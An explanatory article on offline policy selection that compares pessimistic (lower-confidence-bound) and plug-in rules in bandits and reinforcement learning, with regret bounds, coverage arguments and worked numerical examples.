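# Pessimistic and plug-in policy selection from offline data: when each does better

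## Two ways to choose a policy from logged data

Offline learning means choosing how to act from a fixed set of past decisions and their results, without being able to collect more data first. For example, a hospital might use its treatment histories to choose a rule for treating the next patient, or a website might use a log of the articles it showed and the clicks that followed to choose what to show the next visitor. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that learning is often restricted to old data when the decisions affect people, because nobody has an accurate simulator of patients or students, and an algorithm that experiments on real ones can harm them while it learns.

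The plug-in rule estimates the value of each option and chooses the option with the highest estimate. The pessimistic rule first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for options with less data, and then chooses the option with the highest result. The two rules often choose the same option. When they don't, which one does better depends on features of the problem that we may not be able to learn from the log.

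### One situation, several actions

The simplest version, called a multi-armed bandit, has a single situation and k possible actions. Each action a has a true mean reward mu_a, its average reward over indefinitely many uses, which the learner does not know. The learner has a log of past actions and the reward that followed each one. Action a appears n_a times in the log, and the average of its logged rewards is m_a (its sample mean). The learner must choose one action using these numbers.

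A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, so with a single situation it is a choice of action. The policy in use when the data were logged is the behaviour policy. The learner usually did not choose it, and it may reflect doctors' habits or an advertising system's revenue targets. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, name two difficulties that follow. One is distribution shift, the difference between the situations and actions in the data and those that the chosen policy will produce. If 99% of a log concerns one action, the estimate for a new policy that always takes the other action rests on the remaining 1%. The other difficulty is limited coverage, which means that the data include too few examples of some options to estimate their value reliably.

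Theorists model the log in slightly different ways. Chen and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy draws each action at random with fixed probabilities, so the counts n_a are also random. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the counts as given and treat only the rewards as random. Both rules are defined the same way in either model, but the theorems can differ because a worst case over rewards alone is not the same as a worst case over both rewards and counts.

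The usual measure of success is regret, the true value of the best action (written a*) minus the true value of the chosen one. Since the log is a random sample, theorists generally average regret over all the logs that the same process could have produced. Regret depends on the estimates only through the choice they lead to, so a learner who badly misjudges every action but still chooses the best one has no regret. An action's gap is the amount by which its true value falls below that of a*.

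### Contexts and sequences of decisions

Most real logs cover many situations. In a contextual bandit, each record holds a context (a patient's symptoms, a search query), the action taken and its reward. The log never shows what reward the other actions would have produced, which is why Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) stress in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* that the problem is not ordinary supervised learning. A policy assigns an action to every context, and its value is its average reward over the contexts where it will be used. If there are only a few contexts, the learner can keep a separate count and average reward for every pair of context and action and apply either rule within each context, as Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) do in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. If there are very many, hardly any pair recurs, so the learner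 needs a statistical model to estimate rewards using data from similar contexts. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes both rules for that case. The greedy (plug-in) policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and the pessimistic policy takes the action with the highest prediction after subtracting an uncertainty term computed from the context's features. The penalty can also apply to whole policies. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), the learner estimates a score for each candidate policy, subtracts a bound on the estimate's error, and selects the policy with the highest result.

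A Markov decision process involves a sequence of decisions. Each action earns a reward and affects which state (situation) comes next, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by gamma^t, with a discount factor gamma between 0 and 1. A contextual bandit is the special case gamma = 0. Distribution shift is more serious in a sequence of decisions, because a policy that departs from the behaviour policy at one step may reach states that don't appear in the log. In small problems, the direct counterpart of the plug-in rule is what Jiang and Xie call certainty equivalence, which estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the log and computes each policy's value as if those estimates were true. The pessimistic counterpart computes an interval for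 each policy's value and chooses the policy whose interval has the highest lower end.

### The rules stated exactly

For a single situation, the plug-in rule is:

choose the action with the highest m_a.

The pessimistic rule, with a penalty b_a for each action, is:

choose the action with the highest m_a − b_a.

The penalty normally comes from a confidence interval, so m_a − b_a is a lower confidence bound on mu_a, and many authors call the pessimistic rule the LCB rule. The standard derivation for rewards between 0 and 1 is short. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of averages, implies that the mean of n independent rewards misses the true mean by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Allow each of the k actions a failure probability of delta/k and solve for t. The result is

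b_a = sqrt(log(2k/delta) / (2·n_a)),

where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − delta, every true mean then lies within b_a of its sample mean, for all k actions at once. This is the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use for the bandit problem. Other assumptions about the noise give other constants, but the penalty usually keeps its shape, falling with the square root of the count.

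Rashidinejad and colleagues set the estimated reward of an action with no records to 0, and their pessimistic rule also subtracts a penalty of 1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, even the plug-in rule never ranks an unlogged action above one with a positive average reward. The plug-in rule's errors due to chance therefore come mainly from actions with only a few records.

Xiao and colleagues place both rules in one family. Each member chooses the action with the highest value of

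m_a + alpha/sqrt(n_a)

for some fixed number alpha. A negative alpha gives a pessimistic rule, alpha = 0 gives the plug-in rule, and a positive alpha gives an optimistic rule, which adds a bonus to actions with few records. (Where only pessimism is at issue, it is simpler to take alpha as positive and subtract alpha/sqrt(n_a) as the penalty.) Optimism comes from online learning, in which the learner acts, sees the result and acts again. There a bonus for rarely tried actions makes good sense, since trying them produces information for later choices. A learner with a fixed log gets no such return. The optimistic rule is still well defined, however, and it sometimes makes the best choice, as when the behaviour policy spent most of its time on poor actions.

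As alpha becomes very negative, the rule chooses the most common action in the log, regardless of the rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues treat this limit as a simple form of imitation learning, in which the learner copies the behaviour policy's most frequent action. As alpha becomes very large, the rule chooses the least common action in the log, again regardless of the rewards.

If all the counts are equal, alpha/sqrt(n_a) is the same for every action. Adding the same number to every estimate does not change their order, so every rule in the family makes the plug-in choice. Suppose instead that there are two actions, and the one with the higher sample mean has fewer records. The pessimistic rule then chooses differently from the plug-in rule exactly when the difference between the two penalties exceeds the difference between the sample means. If the action with the higher sample mean also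 has more records, both rules choose it, whatever the size of the penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and a log holds 1,000 records of action A, with an average reward of 0.60, and 10 records of action B, with an average reward of 0.70. With k = 2 and delta = 0.05, log(2k/delta) is log(80), or about 4.38. The penalty for A is the square root of 4.38/2,000, or about 0.047. The penalty for B is the square root of 4.38/20, or about 0.468, which is ten times as large because B has a hundredth as many records.

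| Action | Records | Sample mean (plug-in score) | Penalty | Sample mean minus penalty (pessimistic score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.553 |
| B | 10 | 0.70 | 0.468 | 0.232 |

The plug-in rule chooses B and the pessimistic rule chooses A, both by clear margins. B leads by 0.10 on the sample means, and A leads by 0.32 after the penalties. This pessimistic rule has an alpha of about −1.48 in the family, but a much milder rule would also choose A, since A overtakes B once alpha falls below about −0.35.

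If B kept its average of 0.70, the pessimistic rule would switch to B and agree with the plug-in rule once B had 102 records, about a tenth of A's count. If the original 1,010 records were instead split evenly between the two actions, with the same averages, each action would have a penalty of about 0.066 and both rules would choose B.

We can't tell from the log which choice is right. A's interval above is narrow, from about 0.55 to 0.65, but B's runs from 0.23 to the top of the scale, so B's true mean could be far higher or far lower than A's. Suppose mu_A is 0.60. If mu_B is 0.70, the pessimistic rule has a regret of 0.10 and the plug-in rule has none. If mu_B is 0.50, the plug-in rule has a regret of 0.10 and the pessimistic rule has none.

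The ten records give some evidence about which of these two cases holds. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, so that B's average means seven successes in ten. The chance of exactly seven successes is about 27% if B's true mean is 0.70 and about 12% if it is 0.50. That favours the higher value by a little over two to one, which is weak enough evidence that outside knowledge could overturn it. B may be rare in the log because experienced staff had learned to avoid it, or because it became available only last week. The counts and averages are the same in both cases, but a sensible person would treat B quite differently in each. A further, statistical reason for caution about B is that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be above the true value it estimates.

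### Where the rules come from

The plug-in rule has a long history in the economics of treatment choice. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) studied how a social planner should use data from a randomised experiment to assign treatments, and judged rules by their largest regret. One kind of rule he studied applies the plug-in rule context by context, dividing people into groups by their observed characteristics and giving each group the treatment with the highest average outcome in the sample.

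Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, developed a broader version called empirical welfare maximisation. The planner chooses the rule with the highest estimated average welfare from a set of permissible assignment rules, which law, politics or the need for simplicity may restrict. Kitagawa and Tetenov use "plug-in" only for a narrower method that treats everyone for whom a fitted regression predicts a benefit. Both methods maximise an estimate without deducting anything for uncertainty, so both are plug-in rules in the wider sense. Their theory assumes that everyone in the data had a reasonable chance of receiving either treatment, as a randomised experiment can ensure. A penalty for uncertainty matters much less with such data than with a log that has 1,000 records of one action and 10 of another.

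Website logs are rarely so balanced. Strehl and colleagues studied how to choose advertisements using an online advertising company's records, and explain why the plug-in method is risky with such data. Suppose one action appears a million times and another a hundred times. A model fitted to all the records will be fitted almost entirely to the first action, yet the method then selects the action with the highest prediction, which may well be the second.

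Their remedy estimates a new policy's value from the records in which it agrees with the logged action, dividing the reward in each by the estimated probability that the behaviour policy took that action. They set a floor on the divisor to keep the estimate stable, which also makes the estimate pessimistic. If the behaviour policy showed an advertisement 1% of the time and the floor is 5%, the advertisement's estimated value is, on average, only a fifth of its true value. When the estimated probabilities are correct, the method can understate a policy's value on average but cannot overstate it.

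Another way to deal with unbalanced logs is to randomise when collecting them. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) tested an evaluation method on Yahoo! data. The method ideally needs logs from a behaviour policy that chooses articles uniformly at random, and it uses only one record in K when there are K articles to choose from. According to the paper, users may also not put up with fully random recommendations.

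Pessimism became an explicit principle in offline reinforcement learning, where standard algorithms tended to overestimate the value of actions that the log barely covered. Xiao and colleagues list pessimistic remedies that begin with Swaminathan and Joachims in 2015 and grow quickly in number in 2019 and 2020. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits Jin, Yang and Wang, along with Shi and colleagues, with pessimistic methods whose error bounds depend explicitly on how well the data cover the target policy. Chen and colleagues now teach the pessimistic rule as the offline counterpart of optimism. An online learner adds a confidence width to each estimate to encourage exploration, while an offline learner subtracts one to guard against overestimation.

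## When estimation error leads to the wrong choice

Random error in the estimates affects the plug-in rule in two ways. The chosen action's estimate is too high on average, because an action is more likely to be chosen when chance has raised its estimate. Chance can also lead the learner to choose a worse action over the best one, and only this second effect causes regret.

### The winner's estimate is too high

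Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the inflated estimate. The name seems to have started with them, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post whose author published a similar analysis a year after theirs. (Both analyses are Bayesian and shrink the estimates towards a prior.)

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero. The three estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Smith and Winkler call this difference the expected disappointment.

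Choosing any of the three alternatives in this example causes no regret, because they are equally good. A penalty would not change the choice, because the three estimates are equally uncertain. Subtracting 0.85 from the winning estimate would make the forecast right on average, but the learner would still choose the same alternative.

Now suppose the true values are spaced a distance D apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the disappointment and the probability of choosing the best alternative for a range of spacings. Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of 0.22 at D = 1; the correct value is 0.54. The regret in the last column below follows from the same assumptions.

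| Spacing D | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the gap between the alternatives' values grows. Regret rises at first, because each mistake loses more value, and then falls, because mistakes become rare.

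For the plug-in rule, expected disappointment equals expected regret plus the average amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best action. If the estimates are right on average, this average excess can't be negative, because the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for a\*. Expected regret is therefore never more than expected disappointment. It is much less in the first row and makes up most of the disappointment in the last.

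In every row of the table, the pessimistic rule makes the same choices as the plug-in rule. At D = 1, both choose wrongly 27% of the time. So neither a large disappointment nor a high rate of wrong choices is in itself a reason to penalise uncertainty.

### When some actions have very few records

Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a simple case in which unequal uncertainty makes the plug-in rule fail. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2. Every other action gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its true mean is 1/4, which is 1/4 less than the best action's.

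Suppose there are ten of these inferior actions and the log contains each of them once. Each recorded reward is 1 with probability 1/4, and an action with a reward of 1 has a sample mean of 1, which is above 1/2. All ten rewards are 0 with probability 0.75^10, or about 0.056. The plug-in rule therefore chooses an inferior action with probability of about 0.944. Its expected regret is 0.944 × 0.25, or about 0.236, nearly the whole gap of 0.25.

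More records of the best action would not help, because its sample mean is exactly 1/2 however many records there are, and the mistakes all come from the other actions. The expected regret depends on how many rarely logged actions there are and how few records each one has. With one inferior action, logged once, it would be about 0.06. With ten inferior actions, and if the best action wins ties, it would be about 0.045 with ten records of each inferior action and about 0.01 with twenty.

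The pessimistic rule chooses the best action here. Under the Hoeffding penalty from the previous section, with delta = 0.05 and eleven actions, an action with one record has a penalty of about 1.74, so it scores about −0.74 even if that record is lucky. If the best action has 100 records, its penalty is about 0.17 and it scores about 0.33. A much smaller penalty would also work, since with these counts any penalty of the form alpha/sqrt(n_a) with alpha above about 0.56 leads to the right choice every time.

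Rashidinejad and colleagues generalize this in their Proposition 1. For any epsilon below 0.3 and any log size N of at least 500, there is a bandit problem in which the behaviour policy takes the best action at least 10/11 of the time, yet the plug-in rule has an expected regret of at least epsilon.

The proof uses a more extreme problem than the one above. There are N³ actions, which is 125 million when N is 500. The best action always pays 2·epsilon. Every other action pays 2.1·epsilon or nothing, with equal probability, so a single record of the higher reward is enough to put it ahead. The behaviour policy picks the best action 10/11 of the time and otherwise picks uniformly among the inferior actions, which are so numerous that any one of them is very unlikely to appear twice. At least 4% of the records, or 20 out of 500, very likely concern inferior actions. The chance that none of 20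 such records shows the higher reward is about one in a million. The plug-in rule therefore chooses wrongly with probability at least 0.98 and loses 0.95·epsilon each time. Scaling all the rewards up slightly raises the expected regret to epsilon.

The problem in this proposition changes with N, and the number of actions grows much faster than the logged dataset. The proposition therefore doesn't show that more data are useless to the plug-in rule in a fixed problem. If the set of actions is fixed and finite, and the behaviour policy takes each action with positive probability, every action's count grows with the dataset and the regret goes to zero. The proposition is more relevant to a shop with a huge catalogue of products it has rarely recommended than to a choice between two common drugs.

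In the same problems, the pessimistic rule's regret shrinks roughly as 1/sqrt(N), according to a bound derived in the next section. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, find a similar contrast for estimates with known standard errors. Their regret bound for the plug-in rule depends on the largest standard error of any available policy. Their bound for the pessimistic rule, with a large enough penalty, depends on the smallest standard error among the best policies.

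### Unequal noise with equal numbers of records

Uncertainty can also differ between options when the data cover all of them equally well. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, consider a learner who chooses among prediction rules and can compute the loss of every rule on each of n data points. There is no behaviour policy and no distribution shift. Because every rule is evaluated on the same number of points, the Hoeffding penalty is the same for all of them and would never change the choice.

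But some rules have steadier losses than others, and their average losses are then easier to estimate. Maurer and Pontil prove a confidence bound whose width depends on the variance of the losses in the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

sqrt(2·V·log(2/delta)/n) + 7·log(2/delta)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − delta, where V is the sample variance. When V is zero, the first term disappears and the width shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/sqrt(n). This bound is not quite the best possible. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) has a tighter version and finds that the original makes a 95% interval about 11% too long in large samples.

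The bound suggests a pessimistic rule, which Maurer and Pontil call sample variance penalisation. It chooses the option with the lowest value of

average loss + lambda·sqrt(V/n).

(Since lower losses are better, the penalty is added.) Setting lambda = 0 gives the plug-in rule.

The main example has two options. The steady option always loses exactly 1/2. The noisy option loses either 0 or 1, with a mean slightly above 1/2, so the steady option is better. The plug-in rule chooses wrongly whenever the noisy option's sample average falls below 1/2. That average has a standard error of about 1/(2·sqrt(n)). If the noisy option's mean loss is 1/sqrt(n) above 1/2, the gap is two standard errors, and the plug-in rule chooses the noisy option about 2.3% of the time. If the gap is half as large, the rule chooses wrongly about 16% of the time, and its expected regret is about 0.08/sqrt(n). At every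 sample size, some gap produces regret of this order, so the plug-in rule's worst-case regret cannot fall faster than 1/sqrt(n).

Maurer and Pontil prove a high-probability bound on regret under the variance penalty. The bound has two terms, one proportional to the standard deviation of the best option's loss divided by sqrt(n) and one that shrinks as 1/n. The steady option has no variance, so only the 1/n term remains, provided lambda suits the chosen confidence level.

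Maurer and Pontil also ran a simulation with 500 options. Each option's loss took one of two equally likely values, a − b or a + b. They drew the mean a at random between 1/4 and 3/4, and the standard deviation b between 0 and 1/4. Averaged over 10,000 random problems, the variance penalty with lambda = 2.5 gave lower regret than the plug-in rule for samples of 10 to 500. The improvement was consistent but, as they point out, small compared with the best option's loss of about 1/4.

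They also acknowledge that the penalty does worse than the plug-in rule if the better options have the larger variances, which they consider a somewhat unnatural situation. Suppose the two options and lambda = 2.5 stay the same, but the noisy option is now better than the steady one by 1/sqrt(n). In large samples its penalty is about 1.25/sqrt(n), which is more than its true advantage, so the penalised rule makes the wrong choice about 69% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the plug-in rule. When the noisy option was worse by the same amount, the penalty prevented nearly all of the plug-in rule's mistakes, but the plug-in rule made those mistakes only 2.3% of the time.

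So the case for the penalty in this example depends on which option we expect to be better. Maurer and Pontil's assumption is easier to accept for prediction rules than for logged decisions. With logged decisions, uncertainty comes largely from small counts, and a small count may be unrelated to an action's quality, as with action B in the previous section.

### How gaps limit the damage

The two-option example gives regret of order 1/sqrt(n) only because the difference between the options shrinks as the sample grows. If the difference stays fixed, the plug-in rule does far better. Estimation error causes regret only when it reverses the order of two options, which is less likely when the difference between them is large.

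Take two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, n records each and a gap of g. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worse action comes out ahead with probability at most exp(−n·g²), so expected regret is at most

g·exp(−n·g²).

For a fixed gap, this bound falls exponentially as n grows. For a fixed n, it is largest when g is 1/sqrt(2n), where it equals about 0.43/sqrt(n). With 400 records of each action, the bound peaks at about 0.021, when the gap is about 0.035. For a gap of 0.2, it is less than one ten-millionth. The same rule therefore has an exponential rate on a fixed problem as its data accumulate and a 1/sqrt(n) rate on the hardest problem at each sample size.

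With unequal counts n_a and n_b, the probability of a reversal is at most exp(−2g²/(1/n_a + 1/n_b)), which depends mostly on the smaller count. In the failure case above, an inferior action has one record and the gap g is 1/4. Even with unlimited records of the best action, the bound is 0.88, which is almost no guarantee against a reversal.

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to sequences of decisions. They study greedy (plug-in) policies based on estimates of each action's long-run value in each state. The margin of a state is the difference in true long-run value between its best action and the next best. (States where all the actions are equally good don't matter, since no choice there is wrong.)

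The margin condition limits how often small margins occur. Under any policy the method might choose, the share of time spent in states with a margin between 0 and t must be at most (t/t0)^beta, for some constants t0 and beta. A larger beta allows fewer close decisions.

Suppose the estimates are typically wrong by about e. In states with margins much larger than e, the greedy policy almost always chooses correctly. In states with margins of about e or less, it may choose wrongly, but each mistake loses only about e, and these states make up at most about e^beta of all states. Regret is therefore about e^(1 + beta), up to constants. Since e usually shrinks as 1/sqrt(n), regret shrinks as n^(−(1 + beta)/2).

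Every problem satisfies the condition with beta = 0, which gives the usual 1/sqrt(n) rate for regret. Hu and colleagues show that beta is 1 when the true values are linear in known features and the states are spread smoothly enough, so regret shrinks as 1/n. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest nonzero margin, so regret falls exponentially.

They checked the 1/n rate in a simulation with a two-dimensional state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. They used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a regression to each reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Over sample sizes from 64 to 512, regret fell as n to the power −0.96 (±0.08), close to the predicted −1. The behaviour policy chose each action with equal probability, so coverage was about as good as it could be.

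The margin argument also needs good coverage, because it requires accurate estimates for every state and action. Otherwise, the greedy policy can choose an action whose value is badly overestimated. For linear models, Hu and colleagues assume that the logged data vary in every direction of the feature space. With finitely many states and actions, this means that every state-action pair has a positive probability of appearing in the log. Halving the smallest of these probabilities quadruples the number of records their bound requires. In the problem behind Proposition 1, with N = 500, the smallest probability is less than one in a billion.

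The constants in the bound are also very large. For one state, two equally common actions, rewards of at most 1, a gap of 0.1 and almost no weight on the future, the exponential bound applies only with at least about 770 million records. With 2,000 records, the direct Hoeffding calculation puts the expected regret below 0.00001. The theorem is therefore good evidence about how regret falls in well-covered problems, but not about how many records a learner needs. Hu and colleagues note that their exponential rate is not a worst-case rate, because it fails if the gap can shrink towards zero.

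### Smooth problems, where a penalty does not help

In some problems, no small adjustment to the plug-in rule improves it in large samples. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) considers decisions that can vary continuously, such as how much stock a shop should order given past demand. The plug-in rule for this setting is empirical optimisation, which chooses the decision with the lowest average cost in the data.

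Lam compares it with a large family of modified methods, including adding a penalty to the objective and distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected cost over all probability distributions close to the data. The robust method is a form of pessimism. One common version amounts to adding a multiple of the estimated standard deviation of the cost, much like Maurer and Pontil's penalty.

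The theorem assumes that the true cost is a smooth function of the decision and is flat at the best decision. As the sample grows, the number of dimensions must stay fixed and the modification must shrink to zero. The chosen decision must respond smoothly to both the data and the modification, and the modification must affect the cost at leading order.

Under these assumptions, the plug-in method does at least as well as any of the modified methods in large samples. This holds for average regret and for the average of any increasing convex function of regret, such as its square, so even a decision maker who especially dislikes large losses has no reason to prefer a modified method.

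A one-dimensional version shows why. Near the best decision, cost rises with the square of the distance from it. The plug-in decision misses by a random error with mean zero and variance v/n. A penalty moves the decision by a further amount c. If h is the curvature of the cost, average regret is then about

(h/2)·(v/n + c²).

The penalty adds c² to the expected regret without reducing any other part of it. This addition is negligible if c is much smaller than 1/sqrt(n), but regret is noticeably worse if c is about the same size as 1/sqrt(n) or larger. The random error is equally likely to fall on either side of the best decision, so shifting the decision in a fixed direction hurts about as often as it helps, and the squared loss gives the bad cases more weight.

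Lam reconciles this with the classic result that a well-chosen penalty improves the average accuracy of linear regression. The improvement is real but of order 1/n², whereas regret is of order 1/n, so the improvement becomes negligible relative to regret as the sample grows. The theorem also concerns only the quality of the decision. A robust method may still be useful for reporting, because it can provide a reliable upper limit on the loss from the chosen decision.

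The failure case of Rashidinejad and colleagues breaks these assumptions. Its actions are separate alternatives, so a small estimation error can switch the choice from the best action to an inferior one and lose the whole difference in value between them. A small error in a smooth problem changes the decision only slightly, with little loss. The large-sample assumption also fails, because each inferior action has only one record however large the log is, and in the proof of Proposition 1 the number of actions grows with the log.

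Unlike a log of decisions, the shop's data also cover all of its options, because each day's demand shows what every possible order would have cost.

Lam's list of settings where other methods can do better includes small samples, high-dimensional problems and problems without the required smoothness. In some problems without that smoothness, a variance penalty makes regret shrink at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/sqrt(n), the same improvement that Maurer and Pontil found with their two options.

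## The guarantee for pessimism and what it assumes

The main theoretical argument for the pessimistic rule is a regret bound with a short proof. Suppose every action's true mean differs from its sample mean by at most its penalty, which happens with probability at least 1 − delta under the Hoeffding penalty. Then the pessimistic rule's regret is at most twice the penalty of the best action, however uncertain the other actions are. The learner therefore needs plenty of data only about the best action, and doesn't have to know which action that is.

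### The argument line by line

Write mu(a), m(a) and b(a) for the true mean, sample mean and penalty of action a, and let c be the action the rule chooses. For the pessimistic rule:

1. mu(a\*) ≤ m(a\*) + b(a\*), because the best action's true mean lies within its interval.
2. m(a\*) + b(a\*) = [m(a\*) − b(a\*)] + 2b(a\*), by rearrangement.
3. m(a\*) − b(a\*) ≤ m(c) − b(c), because the rule chose the action with the highest score.
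4. m(c) − b(c) ≤ mu(c), because the chosen action's true mean also lies within its interval.

Putting these together gives

mu(a\*) − mu(c) ≤ 2b(a\*).

The chosen action's penalty does not appear in the result because the rule subtracted it before choosing. The plug-in rule does not subtract a penalty, so it guarantees only that m(a\*) ≤ m(c), and m(c) may exceed mu(c) by as much as b(c). Its regret is therefore at most b(a\*) + b(c). This bound can be large if the chosen action has few records.

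In the running example, with 1,000 records of A and 10 of B, the penalties are 0.047 and 0.468. Regret can't exceed 1, and the pessimistic rule's bound on it is 0.094 if A is best and 0.936 if B is best. When the plug-in rule makes a mistake, its bound is the sum of the two penalties, 0.515, whichever action is best. The pessimistic rule therefore has a much better guarantee than the plug-in rule if A is best, but a much worse one if B is best. With equal counts, the two guarantees are the same.

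The four lines also work with any other action in place of a\*. As Rashidinejad and colleagues point out, the pessimistic rule therefore competes with every well-covered action, including ones that are not optimal. Its regret is at most the smallest value, over all actions a, of

gap of a + 2b(a).

If B is better than A by 0.10, this gives 0.10 + 0.094 = 0.194, a far more useful bound than 0.936.

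### From penalties to coverage

To express b(a\*) in terms of the size of the log, let N be the number of logged decisions and p the probability that the behaviour policy takes the best action. The coverage coefficient C\* is 1/p. It equals 1 if the behaviour policy always takes the best action and 100 if it does so 1% of the time. When there are several situations, we compute a ratio for each pair of situation and action, dividing how often the best policy would produce the pair by how often the pair occurs in the data. C\* is the largest of these ratios.

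A finite C\* is a form of single-policy coverage, since it concerns only the best policy. All-policy coverage requires the same ratio to be bounded for every policy the learner could choose. Suppose a behaviour policy takes one of two actions 99% of the time and the other 1%. C\* is about 1.01 if the common action is best and 100 if the rare one is. The all-policy coefficient is 100 in both cases.

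With N records, the best action appears at least N·p/2 times with probability at least 1 − exp(−N·p/8). Substituting this count into the Hoeffding penalty gives a regret of at most

2·sqrt(C\*·log(2k/delta)/N).

Rashidinejad and colleagues set delta = 1/N and allow for the rare cases where an interval fails or the count is too low. For a fixed number of actions, their bound on expected regret is of order sqrt(C\*·log(N)/N). With two actions and 10,000 records, the full bound is about 0.09 for C\* = 2 and about 0.65 for C\* = 100.

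The bound depends on the number of actions only through the logarithm, so the pessimistic rule still works on the problem behind Proposition 1, where the plug-in rule chooses among N³ actions and its regret never shrinks. In that problem C\* is only 1.1, and the pessimistic rule's regret bound is about 0.045 at N = 100,000.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when C\* is at least 2, every rule has an expected regret of at least order sqrt(C\*/N) on some problem with that coverage, so no rule can do much better than pessimism in the worst case. The proof uses two problems with two actions each. Action 1 has a mean of 1/2 in both. Action 2 has a mean of 1/2 + d in one problem and 1/2 − d in the other, and the behaviour policy takes it with probability 1/C\*. The log has about N/C\* records of action 2, so when d is about sqrt(C\*/N), no rule can reliably tell the problems apart. A rule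 that usually chooses correctly in one must often choose wrongly in the other, and each wrong choice has a regret of d.

The pessimistic rule is therefore worst-case optimal for these problems, up to a logarithmic factor, and Proposition 1 rules out the same claim for the plug-in rule. (If the worst case is taken over rewards alone, with the counts held fixed, Xiao and colleagues find no such difference between the rules.)

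### Choosing the most-logged action

If C\* is below 2, the behaviour policy takes the best action more than half the time. A learner who knows this can ignore the rewards and choose the action with the most records. The choice is wrong only if the best action makes up no more than half the log, which has a probability of at most

(4p(1 − p))^(N/2).

For p = 2/3, so that C\* = 1.5, this bound is about 0.003 with 100 records. The bound for the pessimistic rule with two actions and the same data is about 0.62. The first bound falls exponentially with N, while the pessimistic rule's bound falls only as 1/sqrt(N), ignoring the logarithm.

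Above C\* = 2, the most-logged action can be wrong however large the log is. If the behaviour policy takes the best action 40% of the time and an inferior one 60% of the time, a learner that picks the most-logged action becomes more likely to choose the inferior one as the log grows. The counts do not indicate whether C\* is above or below 2, so choosing the most-logged action requires a prior reason to trust the behaviour policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no single setting of the pessimistic penalty achieves the best rate both above and below 2.

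The results change when there are at least two contexts. With S contexts, the pessimistic rule's expected regret is at most of order

sqrt(S·(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for every C\* of at least 1. When C\* is close to 1, the first term nearly disappears and regret falls as 1/N.

The factor C\* − 1 comes from dividing the contexts into two groups. In the first group, the behaviour policy takes the best action at least ten times as often as all the others combined. When such a context is common enough to affect the result, the best action's penalty is so much smaller than the others' that the rule almost always chooses that action. The remaining contexts make up a share of cases of at most order C\* − 1, and the ordinary 1/sqrt(N) argument applies to them.

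The S/N term covers contexts in which the best action never appears in the log. Even if the behaviour policy always acts correctly, a context that makes up 1/N of cases is missing from a log of N records about 37% of the time, so an exponential rate is impossible.

Choosing the most-logged action within each context no longer works, even if C\* is below 2. In an example with C\* = 1.2 and two contexts, the rarer context makes up just under 20% of the cases where the policy will be used. The log can contain only the best action in the common context, and slightly more records of a bad action than of the best one in the rarer context. The best action then appears in about five-sixths of all records, but the rule chooses the bad action in the rarer context. If each mistake loses the full reward of 1, regret stays near 0.2 however large the log is.

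### Where the penalty moves the error

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the guarantee by splitting regret into three parts. Let q(a) be the score the rule maximises, which is m(a) for the plug-in rule and m(a) − b(a) for the pessimistic rule. Regret is then exactly

[q(c) − mu(c)] + [mu(a\*) − q(a\*)] + [q(a\*) − q(c)].

The first part is the amount by which the score overstates the chosen action's value. For the plug-in rule, this is the disappointment that Smith and Winkler studied. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation, because the same random errors affect both the estimates and the choice. The second part, intrinsic uncertainty, is the amount by which the score understates the best action's value. The best action doesn't depend on the data, so this part averages zero for unbiased estimates. The third part, optimisation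 error, is never positive if the rule chooses the action with the highest score.

The table applies this to the running example, with A's true mean equal to 0.60.

| B's true mean | Rule and choice | Spurious correlation | Intrinsic uncertainty | Optimisation error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Plug-in, B | 0.200 | 0 | −0.100 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | Pessimistic, A | −0.047 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
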